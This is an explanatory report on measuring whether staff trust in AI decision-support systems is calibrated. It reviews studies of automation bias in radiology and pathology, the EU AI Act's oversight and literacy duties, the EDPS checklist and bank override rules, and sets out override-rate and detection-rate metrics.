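# Measuring whether staff trust in AI systems is calibrated, and requiring organisations to do it

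## What it means for staff trust in an AI system to be calibrated

Trust in a system is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. The idea comes from research on workplace automation, where operators had to decide when to leave a task to a machine and when to step in. Many more people now face the same decision because of AI. Banks use AI systems to score credit applications, hospitals to mark suspicious areas on scans, and public agencies to assess benefit claims. Often, a member of staff then accepts or overrides the system's output, such as a score, category or recommendation. The organisation that uses the system is its deployer, as distinct from the provider that builds or sells it.

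Having staff check an AI system's outputs protects people from the system's mistakes only if staff notice them. Staff who accept every output add little but delay, and those who override too freely discard good outputs as well as bad ones. Many rules depend on this check, but few require deployers to find out how well it works. Measuring that requires defined terms, because people use "trust" to mean several things that need to be measured separately.

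### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

*Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023), a survey of 96 studies, uses the definition of trust by the researchers John Lee and Katrina See. They define trust as a person's attitude that a system will help them reach their goals in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Trust therefore has no role where the outcome is certain or nobody cares about it.

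Reliance is whether a person acts on the system's output. An observer can record it without knowing the person's attitude to the system, and it may not match that attitude. A benefits caseworker may think poorly of a fraud-scoring system but follow its flags anyway, because every override requires a written justification and a talk with a supervisor. A pharmacist may think highly of a dose-checking system but still recalculate each dose for a newborn, because a mistake could kill. A questionnaire would record higher trust for the pharmacist, even though the caseworker is the one who lets wrong outputs through.

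Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found a gap of this kind in an experiment on identifying aircraft. They compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with 702 people aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had attended university. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice that the researchers attributed to an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The two groups scored almost the same on trust in AI, 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public. The cadets nevertheless changed their answers much less often: 14% of the time against 23% in the paper's summary statistics, and 6.5% against 11.6% in its breakdown by type of advice. They had also identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in the practice round, against 52% for the public, so they had less reason to take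 anyone's advice. A trust score does not capture that. (The public had answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, which weakens the comparison somewhat.)

Neither trust nor reliance is good in itself. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and not following it when it is wrong, judged case by case. After reviewing 22 experiments that measure appropriate reliance, Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that trust scores are a poor guide to it. Counts of how often people agree with the AI are also a poor guide, because someone who accepts every output of an accurate system will make good decisions without exercising any judgement.

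### The four outcomes of one decision

An output is right or wrong, and staff accept it or override it. That gives four possible outcomes.

| | Staff accept the output | Staff override the output |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance (a caught error) |

Under-reliance can do as much damage as over-reliance, which gets most of the attention. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

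Two human tendencies make some of these outcomes more likely. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgement, even when there is evidence that the algorithm does better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are. In one experiment the report cites, 2,784 participants corrected AI-suggested annotations. They left more wrong suggestions uncorrected when a correction took extra effort, and also when they held a more favourable view of AI. Attitudes are therefore one of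 several influences on behaviour.

Over-reliance, which means accepting a wrong output, does not by itself show automation bias, the tendency to accept outputs without checking them properly. A radiologist may examine a wrong output thoroughly and still accept it because the case is hard. Kahn and colleagues label every switch to wrong AI advice as automation bias. The label is defensible because they count only the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to verify the answer themselves. A deployer that has only a log of decisions and outcomes can count cases of over-reliance but has to infer automation bias.

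The table also depends on someone being able to tell whether the AI was right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that often no one can. In their example, a hiker asks an AI tool which of two paths is shorter. The tool answers correctly and the hiker takes that path, but it has no shelter, and a storm catches the hiker, who falls. The recommendation was correct about distance but useless for getting home unhurt. They argue that calibration suits problems with known options and a fixed goal, and that researchers have applied it to many problems with neither. The objection is strongest for open-ended advice and much weaker where the answer can be checked, as when a biopsy later confirms a tumour. Any measurement of staff reliance therefore needs a reference standard, meaning the source used to decide whether an output was right. Without a defensible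 one, the four outcomes have no definite counts.

### Why calibration has two levels

Suppose an AI system gets 10 of every 100 outputs wrong, and two clerks each override 10 of every 100. Both have a sensible overall level of reliance. The first clerk overrides outputs more or less at random, so on average catches one wrong output and rejects nine right ones. The second catches eight wrong outputs and rejects two right ones. If each decision is a yes or no, the first clerk ends up with 18 mistakes per 100, more than the AI's 10 alone, and the second ends up with 4.

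Staff have to get two things right, their overall level of trust in the system and their judgement of individual outputs. The overall level is the coarser of the two. It reflects what staff believe about the system in general and determines how closely they check its outputs. Telling good outputs from bad ones is a separate skill and requires some cue in the individual case, such as a second source of information, an odd feature of the file, or a sense of where the system tends to fail. Without such a cue, staff can only get the overall level right, and the best they can do is follow the system if it errs less often than they do, and their own judgement if it doesn't.

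The West Point experiment happens to separate calibration to an adviser's general reliability from calibration to individual recommendations. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in training. Cadets switched to the advice of the well-tested ones nearly twice as often (8.5% against 4.6%), while the public switched at almost the same rate for both (11.7% against 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the cadets were better calibrated, which is true for general reliability. But the experiment paired each description with both right and wrong advice, so the description could not have helped anyone spot a wrong recommendation.

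Case-by-case cues matter a great deal when they are available. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference, gave 184 members of the public 20 logic puzzles and advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. Each piece of advice carried a label of high, medium or low confidence. On some puzzles the label was a good guide (high when the AI was right, low when it was wrong), and on others it pointed the wrong way. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after advice with good labels and by 2 points after advice with misleading ones. Their score for appropriate reliance was 0.47 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. ("Calibration" in that paper means how well the AI's stated confidence matches its own correctness. That is a property of the system, though evidently one on which the staff's calibration can depend.)

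### The 2023 mammography study and the evidence since

The experiment that people in this field mention most often is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Radiology*, May 2023), in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a purported AI system. The radiologists assigned each image a BI-RADS category, the standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The group sizes below come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher, RSNA.

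| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures fit into the four outcomes. A reader who gives the correct category against a wrong suggestion must have overridden it, so the very experienced readers caught at least 45.5% of the wrong suggestions and the inexperienced ones at least 19.8%. They may have rejected more and then picked another wrong category. The middle column shows that when the suggestion was right, readers in every group rejected it and gave a wrong category in roughly one case in five, which means the same radiologists both over-relied and under-relied on the AI within one session.

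The size of the drop may not carry over to ordinary practice. It compares images with right suggestions to images with wrong ones, so it combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated, that its 12 errors in 40 were far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences. It seems right, for now, to treat the study as he does, as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but not as a measure of how large the effect is.

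Later work has filled in some of what was missing, beginning with an unaided baseline. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, the inexperienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable when working alone and only 23.3% with the AI. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for the moderately experienced readers and did not change for the very experienced. Each percentage is based on 30 readings, so the exact values deserve little weight, but the ordering by experience is the same as in 2023. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation using written cases without real images, found the same pattern. The more advanced of its 20 radiology residents had far lower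 odds of automation bias (an odds ratio of 0.09).

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a working AI model with realistic faults rather than a scripted one. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after at least two weeks, with the model's estimate shown. The AI improved the experts' estimates overall, but in about 7% of the assisted assessments, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong estimate when the AI's was also wrong. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The 7% is not directly comparable with the higher mammography figures, because Rosbach and colleagues divide by all assisted assessments, whereas Dratsch and colleagues count only the cases where the AI was wrong. The pathology figure would be higher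 if it were calculated the same way. Some reversals may also be ordinary variation, since nobody read the images twice without AI.

Staff also make errors of omission. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service. On cancers the AI had failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers found) was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. He also reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those given deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model reasoned less accurately than those given sound ones. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

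Professionals also sometimes reject correct AI advice. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), an AI system acted as first reader and a radiologist as second. The second readers missed 45 cancers in 1,760 observations. The AI had correctly flagged 13 of those cancers, but the radiologists dismissed the flags.

The evidence of harm doesn't show that AI makes clinicians worse on balance. It rests on small or artificial studies, and the evidence of benefit is much stronger. Sánchez reports on a Swedish trial that randomised more than 105,000 women, in which AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading. This imbalance in the evidence may partly reflect how researchers design trials, which are usually large enough to detect a benefit but seldom large enough to detect a harm.

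### Why anyone would require measurement

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that putting a person into the process does not by itself produce better outcomes. It criticises the way organisations and lawmakers often count a human check as a safeguard in itself, because staff may lack the time, knowledge or practical authority to disagree with the system. Some hold back from overriding it because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to have been right, which is the caseworker's position in the example above.

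The EDPS discusses HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, began using in 2017 to grade suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool, which the EDPS calls a classic case of automation bias. Frequent agreement alone does not establish automation bias, because following HART was usually appropriate if the tool was usually right. If it was often wrong, the officers provided little protection against its errors. Determining which was the case requires a record of when the tool was wrong and what officers did on those occasions.

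A system's accuracy is no substitute for such a record. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, some with access to the language model GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The model working alone scored 92%, so anyone who had tested only the model would have expected access to it to raise physicians' scores by a large amount.

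A bank or hospital that wants to know whether its own staff catch its AI system's errors cannot take a figure from published research either. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies among the 96 papers they reviewed, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices.

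## What existing rules ask organisations to measure

The EU's AI Act requires organisations to prepare staff to oversee AI systems, but does not expressly require them to find out how those staff perform. A draft European standard contains a clause on testing for automation bias. The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends most of the measurements a deployer would need in a non-binding checklist. The closest binding precedent is a 2013 bank capital regulation, which requires banks to analyse what happened after staff overrode a credit rating.

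| Text | Status in October 2026 | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 (AI literacy) | Binding law, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Providers and deployers of any AI system |
| AI Act, Article 14 (human oversight) | Binding law that does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest | Providers of high-risk systems |
| AI Act, Article 26 (deployer duties) | The same | Deployers of high-risk systems |
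| prEN 18229-3 (human oversight standard) | Draft | Mainly providers |
| EDPS checklist | Voluntary guidance | EU institutions |
| Capital Requirements Regulation, Article 172(3) | Binding law | Banks that use their own ratings to calculate capital |

### Human oversight in the AI Act

The AI Act's main duties concern high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including credit scoring, education and public services. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices, and AI built into products covered by these laws can also count as high-risk. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*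 now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The recitals of the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), cite delays in technical standards and in national enforcement structures.

Article 14 places its duties on the provider, who must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, also requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables overseers to understand what it can and cannot do, interpret its output, override that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

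Article 14 does not expressly require anyone to record how often overseers accept wrong outputs, and it does not mention the other side of calibration, staff who reject correct ones. Its most demanding rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities. Even under this rule, the deployer has no express duty to check whether two people catch more false matches than one.

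Article 26 of the amended Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, sets out deployers' duties. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system's operation according to the provider's instructions, report risks and serious incidents, and keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months. These duties are the same in the earlier text, given in the European Commission's *Article 26*, so the July amendments did not change them.

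Those logs may not be enough to measure reliance. An AI system can record its own output without recording what the caseworker then decided, particularly if the caseworker enters the decision in other software. Six months may also be too short a time to keep the logs. Some borrowers default years after a bank scores them, and an appeal against a refused benefit can take more than six months. The Act sets six months as a minimum and requires a period that suits the system's purpose, so a deployer can keep the logs for longer, subject to data protection law.

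The monitoring duty could cover staff behaviour indirectly. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, so if those instructions included a yearly test of overseers, every customer would arguably have to run one. But providers have little commercial reason to add such a test, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures.

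Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first use. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. The assessment must describe how they will carry out human oversight, and they must send the results to the supervising authority. Because they write this description before their staff have used the system, it cannot contain evidence of how staff behave in real work.

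### Why awareness is hard to enforce

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) give the fullest legal analysis of the awareness duty in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. To their knowledge, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one it names. They point out that the Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties. Providers control the interface and the instructions, but deployers control workload, training, the working environment and whether staff answer for their decisions, all of which can affect automation bias.

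Laux and Ruschemeier try to close this gap by interpreting the competence and training requirements in Article 26 in light of Article 14. On this reading, deployers must also make overseers aware of automation bias, at least where the deployers control its causes. The reading is plausible, but no court has tested it, because neither article applies yet.

They also reject the reading that would suit providers best, in which a warning in the user manual satisfies Article 14. The article requires *effective* oversight, which in their view means nothing if nobody assesses whether the measures to raise awareness worked. This is probably the best argument that the AI Act already implies some duty to measure. However, it rests on one word, and it leaves open what to measure, how often, and what result would be good enough.

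Enforcement is difficult because awareness is a state of mind. An authority could treat automation bias as evidence that the provider or deployer had failed to create awareness, but it would then have to prove the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that this usually takes many decisions and often an experiment, and that re-enacting an oversight process would be slow and expensive. Standardised tests might eventually help, but psychologists still dispute how well the best-known test of unconscious bias, the Implicit Association Test, predicts behaviour. Laux and Ruschemeier are therefore cautious about such tests and expect authorities to depend for now on expert witnesses, who could review what the organisation told its overseers and how quickly those overseers made decisions.

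Much of this difficulty comes from the lack of routine records. A deployer that regularly measured its detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that staff override, would already have the many data points that an authority would struggle to reconstruct. A low rate would show that the check was not working, though it would not by itself establish automation bias. For the people affected by the decisions, whether the check works matters more than the psychological cause.

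A further problem is deciding which outputs were wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier describe an AI system that selects candidates for job interviews. Its provider regards a selection as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the most successful group's. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's and the selection fails the provider's test. An overseer might still judge it fair, and EU discrimination law has relied less on fixed statistical thresholds than on context. Whether the overseer is wrong to accept the selection therefore depends on whose standard applies.

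Naming only automation bias could also lead staff to trust AI systems too little. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may try to comply by encouraging overseers to doubt the system, for instance with frequent notices that an output could be unreliable. Deployers and the people they make decisions about would then be harmed when staff reject correct outputs. Measuring the false override rate, which is the share of correct outputs that staff override, would reveal this problem, but an awareness duty would not.

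Article 14 does not apply to some systems. Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide that a system in an Annex III area poses no significant risk and so is not high-risk, for instance because it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that staff may over-rely on a system that is only meant to support them. No authority reviews the provider's decision in advance.

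Data protection law gives deployers a separate reason to examine how staff behave. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the score was decisive for the lender's final decision, even if a person could decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a deployer could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. Records of how often staff depart from a score would be relevant to the court's test, which concerns the score's influence. But staff who almost always follow a very accurate score could be well calibrated, and their decisions could still count as automated.

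### The weaker duty on AI literacy

Article 4 of the AI Act, on AI literacy, is broader than Articles 14 and 26 because it covers providers and deployers of all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It has applied since February 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. AI literacy means the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to make informed use of AI and be aware of its risks.

The July amendments weakened this duty, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows by comparing the old and new wording. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. They now have to take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, and need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. According to the recitals in the Official Journal of the European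 Union, stakeholders had reported that a strict duty did not suit every type of organisation, and data indicated an extra burden on smaller firms in particular.

When organisations had to ensure a sufficient level, they needed some idea of what level their staff had reached. The new wording lets them offer a course without checking what anyone learned. The Commission must publish practical examples of compliance, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, must adopt recommendations with common objectives. The examples and recommendations could encourage testing, but the article does not require it.

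A literacy test would measure what staff know, but wrong suggestions can mislead even trained staff, as in the trial of physicians that Sánchez describes.

### A draft standard with a clause on testing

Technical standards are meant to turn the AI Act's general duties into specific steps. Once the Commission has approved a European standard and published a reference to it, providers that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but the presumption gives providers a strong reason to do so.

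The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, has a publication date of 7 August 2026, according to the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from the German standards body DIN. The public enquiry, in which anyone can comment, ends on 7 October 2026. The European committee must then deal with the comments before it can adopt a final version, and the requirements may change. This is an early stage for a law that took effect in 2024. In December 2025, the Spanish AI authority AESIA (2025) still referred in its non-binding guide to human oversight to an unfinished draft that combined oversight with logging and transparency.

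The table of contents from DIN includes a section on automation bias and human factors with two clauses, "Awareness of automation bias" and "Testing for automation bias". The draft therefore goes beyond the wording of Article 14, which mentions awareness but not testing. Both clauses fit on one page, so they are unlikely to set out a detailed method. The heading also leaves open who is tested and how often, which matters for calibration. A provider could test a handful of volunteers once before selling the system, or a deployer could test its own staff every year, and either would count. Only a test of the deployer's own staff would show how they perform under their own workload.

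BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework. Part 3*, from the British standards body, is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to its scope statement. This suggests that the test will mostly be the provider's job. Another part of the draft covers oversight measures that the provider specifies and the deployer carries out, and a test could reach the workplace through these measures. A separate international draft, ISO/IEC DIS 42105, also covers human oversight, but its title describes it as guidance and it is not part of the AI Act's system of standards. Its public enquiry ran until 16 February 2026, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025).

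### The EDPS checklist

The most complete set of measurements is in the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* of May 2026. EU institutions can use it to assess their own oversight of systems that make or recommend decisions about people. The EDPS describes it as an aid to reflection and improvement, not a formal compliance tool. It may still have some influence, since the EDPS also supervises EU institutions under the AI Act.

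The checklist recommends performance indicators for oversight, with the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides as examples, and regular reports on them to management. Several of its other items would supply the data:

- The institution records and analyses every override.
- Auditors examine a fixed share of decision logs, for example 10%, including both positive and negative outcomes.
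- Staff periodically make decisions without the system.
- Where it can do so without affecting individuals or harming staff performance, the institution regularly introduces planted errors and records how accurately and quickly staff respond. Airport security uses the same idea when it tests baggage screeners.

Together, these items could cover all four outcomes of a decision. The analysis of overrides would separate errors that staff caught from correct outputs they rejected. The log sample would include outputs that staff accepted, some of which would be wrong. To find those errors, auditors would have to decide the sampled cases again, because checking only that each file was complete would not reveal them.

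The checklist gives no formulas or target values, and its main indicator, the error detection rate, can be calculated in more than one way. Suppose staff catch 30 errors in 1,000 outputs, and a later review finds that the system made 40 errors in total. One institution might divide by all outputs and report a rate of 3%, while another might divide by the total errors and report 75%. Only the second figure measures how well staff detect errors. The checklist also has no indicator for the false override rate, although an institution could calculate it if it knew its detection rate, override rate and AI error rate.

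Override frequency is ambiguous too, since staff may often override a system because it is poor or because they distrust a good one. The EDPS treats frequent overrides as a sign of a poor system when it advises institutions not to deploy one that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly. As with the HART tool in Durham, override frequency means little without a record of when the system was wrong.

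### Bank capital rules and overridden ratings

Banks must hold capital in case borrowers do not repay. With their supervisor's permission, some use their own rating systems to estimate this risk. These systems assign each borrower or loan a grade, which staff can sometimes override. An optimistic override can reduce the capital a bank must hold, so supervisors have reason to care whether overrides are sound.

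Article 172(3) of the Capital Requirements Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2013), sets rules for these overrides. A bank must document the situations in which people may override the inputs or outputs of the rating process, and who can approve an override. It must record each override and the person responsible, and analyse how the loans with overridden ratings performed, including separately for each person who overrode them. The rules apply whether or not the rating system uses AI.

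This rule is the closest precedent for a duty to measure calibration because, unlike the AI Act's provisions, it concerns what staff did, compares their decisions with a later outcome, and produces a result for each person. It is also binding, and it shows that lawmakers have been willing to make organisations examine the judgment of named members of staff.

Its main omission is the ratings that staff should have changed but didn't. Suppose two banks each rate 1,000 borrowers and, for simplicity, that every rating proves either right or wrong.

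| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong ratings | 40 | 150 |
| Overrides | 50 | 50 |
| Overrides that corrected a wrong rating | 30 | 30 |
| Share of overrides that were justified | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong ratings left alone | 10 | 120 |
| Detection rate | 75% | 20% |

Analysing only the overrides gives the same result for both banks, because 30 of 50 were justified at each. Yet staff caught three-quarters of the wrong ratings at Bank A and only a fifth at Bank B. If staff never override a rating, the bank has nothing to analyse under this rule, however many wrong ratings they accept.

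Banks could fill this gap fairly easily, since they also see which borrowers with unchanged ratings default. A harder gap to fill is the one left by applicants whom a bank turned down after an override, because nobody can observe whether they would have repaid a loan they never received.

The analysis for each person also needs a lot of data, because a rating is an estimate of probability and a single default does not prove it wrong. Suppose an analyst moves 200 borrowers from a grade with an expected default rate of 1% to a grade with an expected rate of 4%. About two of them should default if the system was right, and about eight if the analyst was right. A bank can probably tell these apart. With only 20 overrides, the expected numbers are 0.2 and 0.8, and the most likely result in either case is no defaults. Many analysts may need years to make enough overrides for a bank to assess their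 judgment.

Article 172(3) is also narrow. It covers ratings that banks have permission to produce themselves for capital purposes, but not fraud alerts or customer service tools, and the AI Act does not extend it to those. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance meet the AI Act's basic monitoring duty by complying with those rules, so even for high-risk AI, financial law largely determines what they must monitor.

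### The United Kingdom, the United States and Singapore

The United Kingdom kept the capital rule when it left the EU. The wording above is the version in force in the UK on 1 January 2024, so the duty to analyse overrides person by person has been binding law in both the UK and the EU.

In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which both supervise banks, took a similar approach in their 2011 guidance on managing the risks of models, known as SR 11-7. They advised banks to evaluate why staff override a model and to track how the overrides perform. They regarded frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improve on the model, as a likely sign that the model needs revision. Like Article 172(3), the guidance starts from the cases that staff changed, and it uses them mainly to learn about the model. It was never law, and a bank should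 check its 2011 wording against what its supervisor expects today.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises the country's financial sector, published non-binding principles on AI and data analytics in 2018. Under these principles, firms should regularly review AI-driven decisions so that the models behave as intended. Such a review could show that a model had become less accurate without showing whether staff had noticed. In November 2025 the authority opened a consultation on more detailed guidelines for managing AI risk across the financial sector.

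## Comparing how often staff override the AI with how often it is wrong

The simplest measure of reliance is the override rate, the share of all AI outputs that staff reject or change. A deployer can calculate it from any software that stores both the AI's output and the final decision, then compare it with the AI error rate, the share of outputs that are wrong. Equal rates can occur when reliance is well calibrated, but they don't prove that it is. If a system errs in 8% of cases, staff could match that rate by overriding 8% of its outputs at random.

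### How the two rates relate

The override rate combines wrong outputs that staff override with right outputs that staff override:

*o* = *e*·*d* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

Here *o* is the override rate, *e* is the AI error rate, *d* is the detection rate (for wrong outputs) and *f* is the false override rate (for right ones).

Suppose an AI system recommends whether a benefits office should approve or refuse each of 10,000 claims a month. Of these recommendations, 800 are wrong, and staff override 800. The error rate and the override rate are both 8%, but staff could have overridden all of the wrong recommendations, some of them or none.

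| | Staff catch every error | Staff catch half the errors | Staff override at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations that staff override | 800 | 400 | 64 |
| Right recommendations that staff override | 0 | 400 | 736 |
| Detection rate (*d*) | 100% | 50% | 8% |
| False override rate (*f*) | 0% | 4.3% | 8% |
| Wrong final decisions | 0 | 800 | 1,472 |

When staff override the AI as often as it is wrong, they reject exactly as many right outputs as they accept wrong ones. The share of wrong decisions is then 2*e*(1 − *d*), where *e* is the AI's error rate and *d* is the share of its errors that staff catch. This is lower than *e* only if staff catch more than half the errors. If they catch half of 800 errors, they leave 400 in place and add 400 of their own, so the office makes as many wrong decisions as it would have by following the AI every time.

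At any override rate, checking reduces the number of wrong yes-or-no decisions only if staff override more wrong outputs than right ones, that is, if *e*·*d* > (1 − *e*)·*f*. This gets harder as the system gets more accurate. In the benefits office, right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 11.5 to 1, so a false override rate of 4.3% cancels out a detection rate of 50%. The comparison treats all mistakes as equally serious, so an office that considers a wrongful refusal worse than a wrongful payment would need to weight them differently.

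Changes in the override rate are ambiguous too. Suppose the rate falls from 8% to 6.2% in the office where staff catch half the errors. The AI may be making half as many errors while staff behave as before, or it may be making just as many while staff catch only 27% of them instead of 50%.

### What the override rate can prove

A low override rate limits the share of errors staff can have caught, because they cannot catch more errors than the number of outputs they override. In the formula, the term (1 − *e*)·*f* cannot be negative, so *d* can be no higher than *o*/*e*. If staff override 2% of recommendations and 8% are wrong, they have caught at most a quarter of the errors, and only if every override was correct. In the benefits office that would mean 200 overrides against 800 errors, with at least 600 wrong recommendations going through.

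If staff override the AI more often than it is wrong, some of those overrides must be needless, and the false override rate *f* is at least (*o* − *e*)/(1 − *e*). If they override 2,000 recommendations but the AI made only 800 wrong ones, staff rejected at least 1,200 correct ones, so *f* is at least 13%.

When the two rates are equal, neither limit is useful, because the detection rate can be anything from 0% to 100%. The comparison is least informative in this case, although a manager who sees 8% for both rates may find the match reassuring.

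To calculate the limit on detection, the error rate has to come from the same cases as the overrides. A provider may have measured an error rate of 8% on its own test data when the true rate on this office's claims is 12%. With an override rate of 8%, staff would then have caught at most two-thirds of the errors. If the office knows only that the error rate is between 5% and 10%, it should use 5%, because the lowest plausible error rate gives the highest possible detection rate. With an override rate of 2%, staff would have caught no more than 40% of the errors.

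### Reporting detection and false overrides separately

A deployer can avoid these ambiguities by reporting *d* and *f* separately. *From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) includes both in a proposed set of measures for human–AI decisions, under the names "reject-on-wrong" and "reject-on-correct". Many other measures don't separate them. *Assessing appropriate reliance* (Fregosi, Campagner and colleagues) reviews the metrics in use and concludes that most capture agreement between people and AI rather than appropriate reliance. When staff either accept or override each output, the agreement rate is 1 − *o*, so it has the same weaknesses as the override rate.

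An office that already knows its override rate needs only two more figures to calculate *d* and *f*. One is the AI error rate, which it can estimate by checking a random sample of all outputs against a reference standard. The other is the share of overrides that were justified, *p*, which it can estimate by checking a sample of overrides. Then

*d* = *p*·*o*/*e* and *f* = (1 − *p*)·*o*/(1 − *e*).

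If half the overrides in the benefits office were justified, *d* is 50% and *f* is 4.3%. Knowing *p* alone is not enough, as the example of the two banks showed.

Lee suggests a single figure, the "reliance slope", which is how much more often people accept the AI when it is right than when it is wrong (*d* − *f*). In the benefits office it is 100 percentage points if staff catch every error, 46 if they catch half, and 0 if they override at random. The slope is easy to explain to a manager, but teams that behave very differently can have the same slope. A team that overrides 10% of wrong outputs and 1% of right ones has a slope of 9 points, as does a team that overrides 54% and 45%. The first team is ten times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one, while the second rejects nearly half of all outputs.

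### Separating skill from readiness to override

Staff who override more outputs usually catch more errors but also reject more correct outputs. A comparison of two teams therefore has to separate how well they recognise errors from how readily they override. Psychologists use signal detection theory for this. In the standard model, a caseworker feels some degree of suspicion about each output and overrides it when that suspicion passes a personal threshold. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but some correct outputs arouse more than some wrong ones.

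The theory gives two measures:

- Sensitivity, *d′* = *z*(*d*) − *z*(*f*), is the distance between the average suspicion for wrong and for right outputs. Zero means that staff cannot tell them apart.
- The criterion, *c* = −½[*z*(*d*) + *z*(*f*)], is the position of the threshold. When the "signal" is a wrong output, a positive value means that staff are reluctant to override.

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%.

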